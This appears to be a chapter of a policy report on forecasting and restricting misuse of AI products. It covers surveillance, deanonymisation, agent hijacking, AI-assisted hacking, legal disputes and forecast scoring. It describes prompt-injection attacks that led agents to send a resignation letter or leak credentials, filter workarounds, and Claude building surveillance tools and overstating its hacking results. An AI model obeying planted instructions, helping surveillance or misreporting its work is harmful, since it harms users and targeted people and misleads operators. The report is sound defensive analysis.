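Suppose one model refuses half of all harmful requests and succeeds at 40 percent of the rest, so it completes 20 percent of the total. Its successor refuses 70 percent but succeeds at 90 percent of the rest, so it completes 27 percent. The company can truthfully announce that the new model refuses more harmful requests, even though users can do more harm with it.

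Claude's refusals were inconsistent in real use in 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software, but its safeguards were less consistent on his other requests. Claude also refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian units, but wrote much of the surveillance software they asked for.

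This probably reflects a limit of the tests. Researchers can score a benchmark task only if it is recognisably harmful, but requests that lead to harm can look ordinary. Someone could ask for a database with a search page and later fill it with records on dissidents, and a man looking for his former partner could say that he has lost touch with a friend. An agent could refuse all 112 of Anthropic's test tasks and still help with both requests.

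### Finding the place and the person

Those tests don't measure how much an assistant can learn from a holiday photo or an anonymous comment, but several studies have looked at this directly.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, which any paying ChatGPT customer could use at the time, on 50 real photos. The model placed 60 percent of them within a mile of where they were taken. Grainge and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models on four collections of images. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61 percent accuracy on photos like those people post on social media, the kind a stalker would have.

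Whether locating a photo to within a mile is accurate enough depends on the task. That is useless for aiming artillery, but it narrows the search to a neighbourhood for a man who knows only that his former partner has moved somewhere in Ohio. He can also ask the assistant about her next photo.

In 2026, Anthropic built tests of how well models can find people from fragments of information, and it reports that newer models do consistently better. It also found that a China-based user had used Claude to help locate particular people and Uyghur businesses in Syria.

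Assistants can also connect a pseudonym to a real name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News, removed the obvious identifying details from their profiles, and asked an agent with web access to identify them. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. This cost $1 to $4 per person, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers estimate the same work would take a human investigator hours.

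The researchers could check the agent's answers because these users had once linked their profiles to their real names. People who do that are probably careless about other clues too, so the agent would do worse against a dissident who has hidden carefully for years. But any mistakes she has made stay online, and a better model can search them again later.

People can be identified even when they expected a professional to protect their privacy. In January 2026, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University examined 24 interviews with scientists from a set that Anthropic had published with names removed. Li used ordinary assistants with web search to link six of the interviews to specific scientific papers, and so to the people who wrote them.

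Twenty-five of the Hacker News names, or one in ten, were wrong. A journalist would catch such errors by making some calls, but a security office that names 1,000 people as critics this way and doesn't check will open files on about 100 people who wrote none of the criticism.

### Surveillance with a smaller staff

Governments have started to use assistants for surveillance. Anthropic says that between January and July 2026 it shut down surveillance operations linked to Mali, China and Iran, among others.

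In Mali, a single consultant working for the state intelligence service used Claude to build an interception platform called Lakana 360. It covers all three national mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards, and can produce a file on any phone number. The consultant designed it to bypass legal rules that require a court order for some records. Claude wrote the software but did not read the intercepted material. Mali's government could already compel phone companies to cooperate but seems to have lacked engineers. A reviewer who worried only about browsing would have missed this case, because the relevant test was an ordinary one of how well the assistant writes code.

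Anthropic says that a Chinese operation that collects intelligence on religious groups, which used to need many teams of analysts, is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. Elsewhere in China, a city's cyber police unit used the browsing loop for routine office work, having Claude extract material from websites through a browser, query a government database and send supervisors a daily report.

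One of the Iranian units analysed 155,216 tweets with Claude's help and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A person would need about 430 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks, just to read the tweets at ten seconds each.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases can't show how common such surveillance is. Anthropic also sees only what people do with its own products, and it doesn't know how accurate the files were. An office that produces thousands of investigations a month might be producing many inaccurate ones, but a person can still lose their job or freedom over a badly researched file.

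None of the surveillance cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. Timing explains part of this, since the first Fable model became available to the public only in June 2026. Fable and Mythos also have stricter safeguards. Still, the cases show that older and cheaper models were already good enough to use for this work. Assistants have been able to translate and summarise text and write database software well for some time. A company that looks for security uses only when it releases its best model will overlook the product most people use.

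Anthropic banned the accounts, but Jacob Klein, who runs its threat intelligence team, told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models once the company's safeguards became too much trouble (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). Lakana 360 runs on models installed in Mali, so the ban stopped the consultant from developing it further with Claude but left the platform working. Claude added a lot for the intelligence service while the consultant was building the system, but it may add almost nothing now.

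### When an outsider takes over the agent

In the second danger, the user is the victim. A language model receives the customer's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words, and it cannot always tell which are instructions. A stranger can therefore redirect the agent by writing instructions on a page, an attack security researchers call *prompt injection*. An agent that reads reviews of contact lenses may also have access to the customer's email and saved credit card, so a planted review could cost her much more than $60.

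In December 2025 OpenAI described an attack on its Atlas browser that its own automated testing had found. A user asked the browser's agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent followed instructions planted in an email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI fixed that weakness but said nobody is likely ever to solve the problem of planted instructions completely.

Attempts to hijack browsing agents have become much less successful in tests. In August 2025 Anthropic tested an agent in the Chrome browser with 123 hijacking attempts across 29 scenarios. The attempts succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. By November the company reported a success rate of about 1 percent against Opus 4.5 for a simulated attacker that adapted its attempts, and said this was still a meaningful risk.

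Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker, because he writes the text once and then waits. If 50,000 agents read a popular page in a day and 1 percent obey the text planted there, 500 agents follow his instructions. A human con artist with the same success rate would have to make 50,000 phone calls to deceive 500 people.

Attackers can do more with a hijacked agent when the agent is more capable. *WASP* (Evtimov et al., 2025) found that agents began to follow planted instructions in 16 to 86 percent of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in no more than 17 percent. The agents often got confused partway through, as they did with their users' tasks. A developer who fixes this confusion for customers also helps attackers reach their goals, so the hijacking rate has to fall just to keep harm from rising.

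Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal has already used the technique against an AI vendor. The criminal planted instructions in the vendor's automated testing system, which then disclosed its credentials, including keys to several companies' AI models. The same person attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with similar methods, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never did. A shopper's browser has the same weakness as the testing system.

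Refusal training and account bans help little against this danger, because the customer has asked for nothing harmful and the attacker may never have had an account. Hijacking therefore needs its own threat profile in a register of security uses. The profile should focus on what the agent can reach once somebody else controls it, since an attacker gains little by taking over an agent that can only read public pages.

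### New attacks or cheaper ones?

The espionage campaign of September 2025 is the best-known case of an AI system carrying out attacks. According to Anthropic, the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one stage, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

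Almost everything else about the campaign was familiar. The group used standard, freely available security tools and focused on connecting them to the model. Claude also exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. The report includes no technical traces that outsiders could use to confirm the account, so Anthropic is the only source for the 80 to 90 percent figure.

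Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since seen many other attackers use similar tools. In May 2025 it had predicted that, up to 2027, AI would mostly increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques. But as late as 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

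Two months later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were combining free hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. These tools worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

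Richard Horne, who heads the agency, made the same point earlier that month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported him as saying that the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale. Klein similarly told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper, but that governments are still watching the people they always watched.

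However, some attackers are using AI to find new flaws as well as old ones, even if they then do familiar things such as stealing records. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and break into at least four sites. A group in China found several unknown flaws in a security product.

The latest test results also suggest that the NCSC's November findings describe cheap tools rather than what the best models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов* ("Twelve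 attempts, twelve successes", 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same result. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

"Cheaper but familiar" is still the better description of what has happened so far, but it should not reassure anyone much, because the cost of an attack determines who is worth attacking. Suppose a dental practice has records worth $500 to a thief. If breaking in takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, the thief will leave the practice alone however bad its passwords are. If breaking in costs $50, the practice becomes a target for the first time, even though the technique is decades old.

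The NCSC's finding that the tools give the typical attacker no new capability applies to attackers who were already capable. But the consultant in Mali and the French-speaking activist probably could not have done their work at all without an assistant.

Hijacking an agent is the only clearly new kind of attack among these, because it requires a victim who has given an agent her passwords and let it read text written by strangers. Con artists have always tricked employees into letting them in, but they can now target thousands of assistants at once with a single message on a web page.

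## Deciding what to do with a forecast

When a reviewer finds that a security use has crossed its threshold, or soon will, someone in the company has to decide how to respond. The table lists seven responses, roughly in order of how much they burden ordinary customers.

| Response | Cost to ordinary customers | Threat profiles it affects most | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | None | None yet; suits uses well below their thresholds | The use begins between two reviews |
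| Log and monitor | Some privacy | Repeat offenders, anyone who fears the police | Each request looks ordinary, or the user is the police |
| Limit rate or scale | Small, except for heavy users | Mass fraud, bulk surveillance | A stalker needs only a few requests; a gang opens many accounts |
| Verify customers | Time and anonymity | Fraudsters, buyers under sanctions | Criminals steal identities; officials and abusive partners use their own |
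| Narrow the feature | A function some people liked | Whoever needs the missing part | The useful and harmful skills are the same, or the actor fills the gap |
| Release in stages | Months of waiting | Opportunists | Hand-picked testers behave better than the public |
| Withhold | The whole feature | Anyone without a substitute | A competitor releases it |

The right choice depends on the threat profile. With a limit of 20 face searches a day, an agency would need 500 days to check the 10,000 people who pass a checkpoint in one day, but a stalker looking for one woman would never notice the limit. Asking for identity documents would discourage a fraudster but do little to deter an intelligence officer, who is breaking no law of his own country, or the former partner using the lost-pet app.

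Monitoring is more useful when the company looks at patterns instead of single requests. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest flagging people who repeatedly make suspicious-looking requests and keeping the method quiet, much as tax authorities don't explain how they detect fraud. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how many innocent people the company flags. The logs are also sensitive, because they record who searched for whose face, and police could demand them or thieves could steal them.

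Filters are a common way to narrow a feature, but they block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not produce a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Someone who wanted a violent picture could get around the filter by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

Monitoring, rate limits and customer checks work only while the product stays on the company's servers. Once people can download a model, they can usually remove its restrictions. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

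### When a restriction is justified

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. Someone obtains a capability and misuses it, the misuse harms somebody, and society responds. A company or government can step in at any stage. Restricting the capability is the bluntest option because it happens before anyone knows what a particular user will do. For example, a question about how to break into a network might come from a thief or from the network's own security staff.

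They therefore generally prefer later measures, and argue for restricting a capability when those measures are not enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can target misuse without hindering much ordinary use.

Voice cloning is a fair test of these criteria. Suppose a cloning service is considering a consent check that requires the speaker to read aloud a sentence the service has just made up. A fraudster who has only an old recording of somebody's son couldn't easily pass. He could produce the sentence with a free cloning program, but if he has that program, he may not need the service.

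The first condition partly holds. Banks can delay unusual transfers and a suspicious mother can ring her son back, but many victims send the money abroad within minutes. Anderljung and Hazell point out that American law generally limits a cardholder's losses from credit card fraud to $50, which gives card companies a reason to prevent it. People who make a bank transfer themselves usually have weaker protection.

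The harm is serious for each victim but far smaller than that of a chemical weapon, so this condition is the weakest of the three.

The consent check does very well on the third condition, since most customers are cloning their own voices and can read a sentence. Someone like the young patient in the Voice Engine tests would be an exception. The company could have a person review such cases, much like the approval process Anderljung and Hazell propose for researchers who need restricted information about toxins. Overall, the criteria support a consent check but give little reason to withdraw the product.

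They also offer a way to put numbers on the choice:

value ratio = harm from all misuse ÷ value of all ordinary use

targetedness ratio = (share of misuse affected ÷ share of ordinary use affected) × (average effect on that misuse ÷ average effect on that ordinary use)

Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If the result is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, not counting the cost of running it.

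### A decision in numbers

Suppose customers make a million legitimate clones a year, each worth $20 more to them than their next best option, for a total benefit of $20 million. Fraudsters make another 2,000, which cause an average of $5,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The value ratio, harm divided by benefit, is 0.5. Withdrawing the product affects customers and fraudsters equally, so its targetedness ratio is 1. The result is 0.5, so withdrawal destroys twice as much value as the harm it prevents.

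The consent check stops 60 percent of the fraudulent clones and 3 percent of the legitimate ones, so its targetedness ratio is 20. It prevents $6 million of harm, which is 10 times the $600,000 it costs customers. Running the check costs another $200,000 a year.

These sums assume that people who can't use the service give up. The next table allows for some of them to switch to something equally good. All the figures are invented.

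| Situation | Fraudsters who switch | Customers who switch | Net benefit of the check | Net benefit of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No equivalent elsewhere | 0% | 0% | $6m − $0.8m = $5.2m | $10m − $20m = −$10m |
| Rival services without checks | 50% | 50% | $3m − $0.5m = $2.5m | $5m − $10m = −$5m |
| Equivalent open model | 95% | 60% | $0.3m − $0.44m = −$0.14m | $0.5m − $8m = −$7.5m |

When fraudsters and customers switch at the same rate, as in the second row, the harm prevented and the value lost fall in proportion, so the check is still worthwhile. The open model shifts this balance because fraudsters have more reason than customers to put up with installing it, but the benefit of the check still outweighs the lost value until about 93 percent of fraudsters switch.

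If each fraud did $25,000 of harm and no equivalent product were available, withdrawing the product would gain $30 million, slightly more than the $29.2 million from the check. Once an equivalent open model existed, withdrawal would lose $5.5 million a year, while the check would still gain about $1.1 million. A company can therefore be right to withhold a dangerous enough product at first, then release it with safeguards once an equivalent is available.

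No one knows how often users actually switch to other tools. Some users whom Anthropic banned moved to open models, but the man who made the fake Biden recording used a paid service rather than a free program.

A restriction can be worth having even if it will later stop working. If an equivalent open model is six months away, the check prevents $3 million of harm before then and costs $400,000. Rivals' behaviour can also change. If five companies each drop their checks because fraudsters could go to the other four, fraudsters can use all five services. An industry agreement or a law could make all five companies keep their checks.

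The company pays for the check and loses customers, while the benefits go to people who may never have heard of the company. It will therefore probably do less than these sums justify.

### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company that publishes an open model can't monitor its users or ask for their consent, so it has to limit what the model can do before release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do.

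Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3 percent. K3 had also scored 32 percent on a different test of exploits by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

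The cuts therefore made only a small difference. If each attempt costs an attacker the same amount, each success now costs about 12 percent more. The attacker could also use another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent according to Moonshot.

DeepSeek's score suggests that the cuts had some effect, since K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been the best open model on this test. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, in attacks on three whole simulated networks, which were new and had stronger defences. No open model had reached that level before. Neither model finished AISI's hardest network.

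Removing data probably did so little because breaking software takes much the same understanding as writing and repairing it. The method should work better when the harmful skill depends on material that ordinary users don't need. For example, the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual images from its training data, and an image generator doesn't need those images to draw a bicycle.

For many consumer features, it makes more sense to restrict the product than the model. A photo app could group faces only in pictures taken with the customer's own phone, which would hinder an officer who uploads drone footage. It would also stop a customer from sorting her grandmother's scanned wedding pictures, and the officer could try to fake the camera information attached to a picture.

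Moonshot's comparison is still valuable because companies rarely publish results for a model both with and without a safeguard. Maier suggests that other developers could publish the same comparison for their own models.

### When the customer is the state

Anderljung and Hazell limit their analysis to cases that most people would call misuse. Their weighing of harms against benefits is harder to apply when a state wants to buy a product for a lawful purpose, because the company and the customer may disagree about whether the use is a harm or a benefit. Such a disagreement led to the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

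The US military began using Claude in its operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The argument was largely about who would have the final say, since the Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude in either way, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

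On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its Anthropic contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Justice Department told a court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

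The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocks the first designation while the case continues |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Finds the first designation to be unconstitutional retaliation |
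| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it.

The government argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that might restrict a tool it is using, and that decisions about national defence belong to officials. In April the Washington judges weighed a "contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. In September the majority added that the Secretary had acted within his authority when he balanced the risks of a new technology.

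Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile states and other bad actors, and that the Pentagon punished an American company for disagreeing with it. The law refers to the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying that the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

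Anthropic also says in its petition for rehearing that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in tools that won't stop working during an operation, but it could have protected that interest by buying from someone else. It told Anthropic that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, according to the petition that Anthropic (2026) filed in March. That claim seems inconsistent with its demand that the company keep supplying Claude for up to six months. However, Anthropic's limits could affect the military even if the Pentagon bought nothing from the company directly, because another supplier might have built Claude into its own product.

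A developer who foresees a military use and wants to limit it should agree on limits with the military before it comes to rely on the product. Claude had been in use for about two years when the dispute became public, an example of Collingridge's problem that a technology is harder to control once people depend on it. The developer should also expect to risk more than one contract. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

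The ruling also creates a conflict between protecting the public and selling to the military. A company must be able to monitor its customers and cut them off to stop fraudsters, but under the majority's reading, being willing to use similar powers against the Pentagon can make the company a security risk. This conflict doesn't arise when an officer opens a free account, as in Gaza, because the company has no chance to negotiate.

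### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making this kind of forecasting a legal duty. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Makers of "high-risk" systems must assess and manage the risks of such misuse.

Most consumer features are not high-risk under the Act. The category includes systems for identifying people remotely by their faces and many police tools, but the lost-pet finder and a photo app that sorts a customer's own albums probably fall outside it. The duties for these high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is how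 Clearview started, has applied since February 2025.

The duty could discourage companies from keeping a register of security uses. A register is good evidence of what a company could foresee, so a cautious lawyer might advise against keeping one. Well-documented precedents weaken that advice, because even without a register, a company would now struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an army using a photo app to look for people.

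The Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A product on general sale is not sold exclusively for those purposes, so its maker must still follow any rules that apply to it, even if an army buys it, but the Act does not govern what the army does with it. The Act has no general exemption for police work.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies with the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could cause large-scale effects on society. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks;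 and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including threats to public security and fundamental rights. These could include mass surveillance, but its absence from the four required risks is consistent with what Khlaaf and her co-authors say about where policymakers direct their attention. A small model that only clones voices would normally fall outside these duties.

Export controls seldom reach consumer features because of exemptions for publicly available software. The EU has a broader rule for surveillance tools that are not on its control list. Exporters need a licence if the authorities tell them that a buyer may use the tool for internal repression or serious human rights abuses, and they must alert the authorities if their own checks show that a buyer intends to do so. But the rule covers products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it could apply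 to a face search system for a foreign police force and hardly ever to a holiday photo album.

In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not openly published ones. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Companies must still check buyers against official sanctions lists, which helps when a listed agency asks for a contract but not when one of its officers signs up with a personal email address.

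## Checking forecasts against what happened

After a company adds a consent check or withholds a feature, it can find out whether the prediction behind that decision was right, but only if someone wrote the prediction precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. "Stalkers could misuse this feature" is too vague to test because it is true of almost any product with a map.

### Writing a forecast that can be scored

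A scorable forecast gives a type of actor, a use, a date, the evidence that would count, and a probability. For the lost-pet app, a reviewer might write: "By 31 December 2028, a private individual in the United States will have used the app to find a former partner who was hiding from them. A court filing, a police statement or a news report with a named source will count. The probability is 40 percent." The date is needed because the reviewer could otherwise always say that it will happen eventually. The rule on evidence helps prevent disputes over whether a rumour counts.

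RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) shows how detailed the rules for checking a forecast can be. It asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The rules list who may attribute the attack to a state, count an outage of two hours or a loss of more than $1 million as disruption, and exclude pure espionage. The 67 forecasters gave a final probability of 4 percent, and the question resolved as "no".

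Even under these rules, the result could depend on a journalist's choice of words, because a credible report that calls an attack "AI-powered" is enough to show that AI played a substantial part. The 4 percent is the crowd's last estimate before the deadline, when hardly any time was left for an attack. A company should score the probability it wrote down at launch, not one it revised the week before the deadline.

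Events can also narrowly miss a forecast's criteria. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. In such cases, it makes sense to keep the formal result and note the near miss.

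### The Brier score

In 1950 Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score weather forecasts that also works for misuse:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides three real forecasts that can be scored this way. In a survey, 421 people estimated whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models.

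| Rating that might rise | Median forecast | Did it rise? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 |

The average score is about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 percent every time. Two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent, but the error on weapons was larger than the other two combined. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category from its ratings in April 2025. A forecaster who relies on one company's ratings should name a second source in case the company drops a category.

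If we add RAND's question at 4 percent, the squared error is only 0.0016 and the average drops to 0.19. A register full of unlikely uses will therefore get a good score whoever fills it in. To see whether a reviewer has any skill, the company can compare the reviewer's score with that of a simple rule. If 3 of every 100 listed uses happen, writing 3 percent beside each one gives a score of 0.029, and a skilled reviewer should score lower.

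Counting hits is easier but less informative. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, grades its own past predictions and lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48 percent hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were safe bets, and the grades alone don't show which they were.

### How a 2018 report did

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described 19 kinds of attack that AI might make possible or worse. It considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, that is, by February 2023. It said the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score, but we can check what happened and when. The table covers eight of the 19.

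| Scenario | Did it happen? | First documented | Scale | What the authors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages written automatically for each victim | Yes, late | February 2024, by groups linked to states | Widespread, with no reliable count | Attackers could use ordinary chatbots |
| Posing as someone else on a video call | Yes | June 2022, by fake job applicants | One fraud in Hong Kong took about $25 million in 2024 | Job interviews as a way into a company |
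| Sophisticated automated hacking | Yes, late | November 2025 | About 30 targets in the first known campaign, many attackers since | A general assistant could do most of the work |
| Terrorists delivering explosives by commercial drone or self-driving vehicle | Drones yes, vehicles no known case | October 2016, before the report | Frequent in the battle for Mosul | Armies would become the main users of consumer drones |
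| Attacks by swarms of cooperating robots | Yes, by armies | 2021, in reports of Israeli strikes in Gaza | Small groups of drones | How slowly larger swarms would arrive |
| States automating surveillance to suppress dissent | Yes | February 2018, in China's Xinjiang region | A region of about 25 million people | Agencies would also use free consumer apps |
| Realistic fake video of a leader | Yes | March 2022, when Ukraine's president appeared to surrender | Many cases since, often exposed quickly | Private people would be frequent victims of fake video |
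| Personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts | Not documented as described | None | None known | Known campaigns mostly mass-produce generic posts |

Four of the eight happened for the first time on record within the five years: the video calls, the swarms, the surveillance and the fake leader. The drone attacks came before the report, so they don't count as successful predictions, though the report did say that some scenarios were already happening on a small scale. Phishing and hacking came late, but in University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, one of the report's authors described the horizon as "the next five to ten years". With a ten-year limit, six of the eight count as hits. A different selection from the 19 would also change the result.

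The late date for phishing may also reflect when somebody noticed attackers using AI rather than when they started. Brundage and colleagues themselves pointed out that investigators struggle to tell an AI system's work from human labour or simple automation, and a well-written phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

Their broader predictions did better. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people would attack more targets, and they expected attackers to exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Both have happened. Britain's cyber agency has reported the first, and the hijacking of browsing agents is an example of the second. But broad predictions are easier to get right and less useful to developers.

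The most serious omission is fake sexual images of real people. Reddit users were already sharing such videos in late 2017, but none of the 19 scenarios includes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this abuse among the well-documented harms of AI, along with scams and blackmail, but describes the use of AI for political and other manipulation as "not yet widespread". The 2018 report grew out of a workshop of specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Someone who worked with harassment victims would probably have raised the subject.

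### Predicting test scores and predicting real use

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions to resolve. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Over all 38 questions, most of them on other subjects, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

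The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study is closer to misuse. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants thought AI would not do so until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The experts had therefore estimated the current risk assuming that a capability they considered dangerous was years away.

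Newer surveys had similar problems. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, was 62 percent, but the actual score was 82 percent. In spring 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

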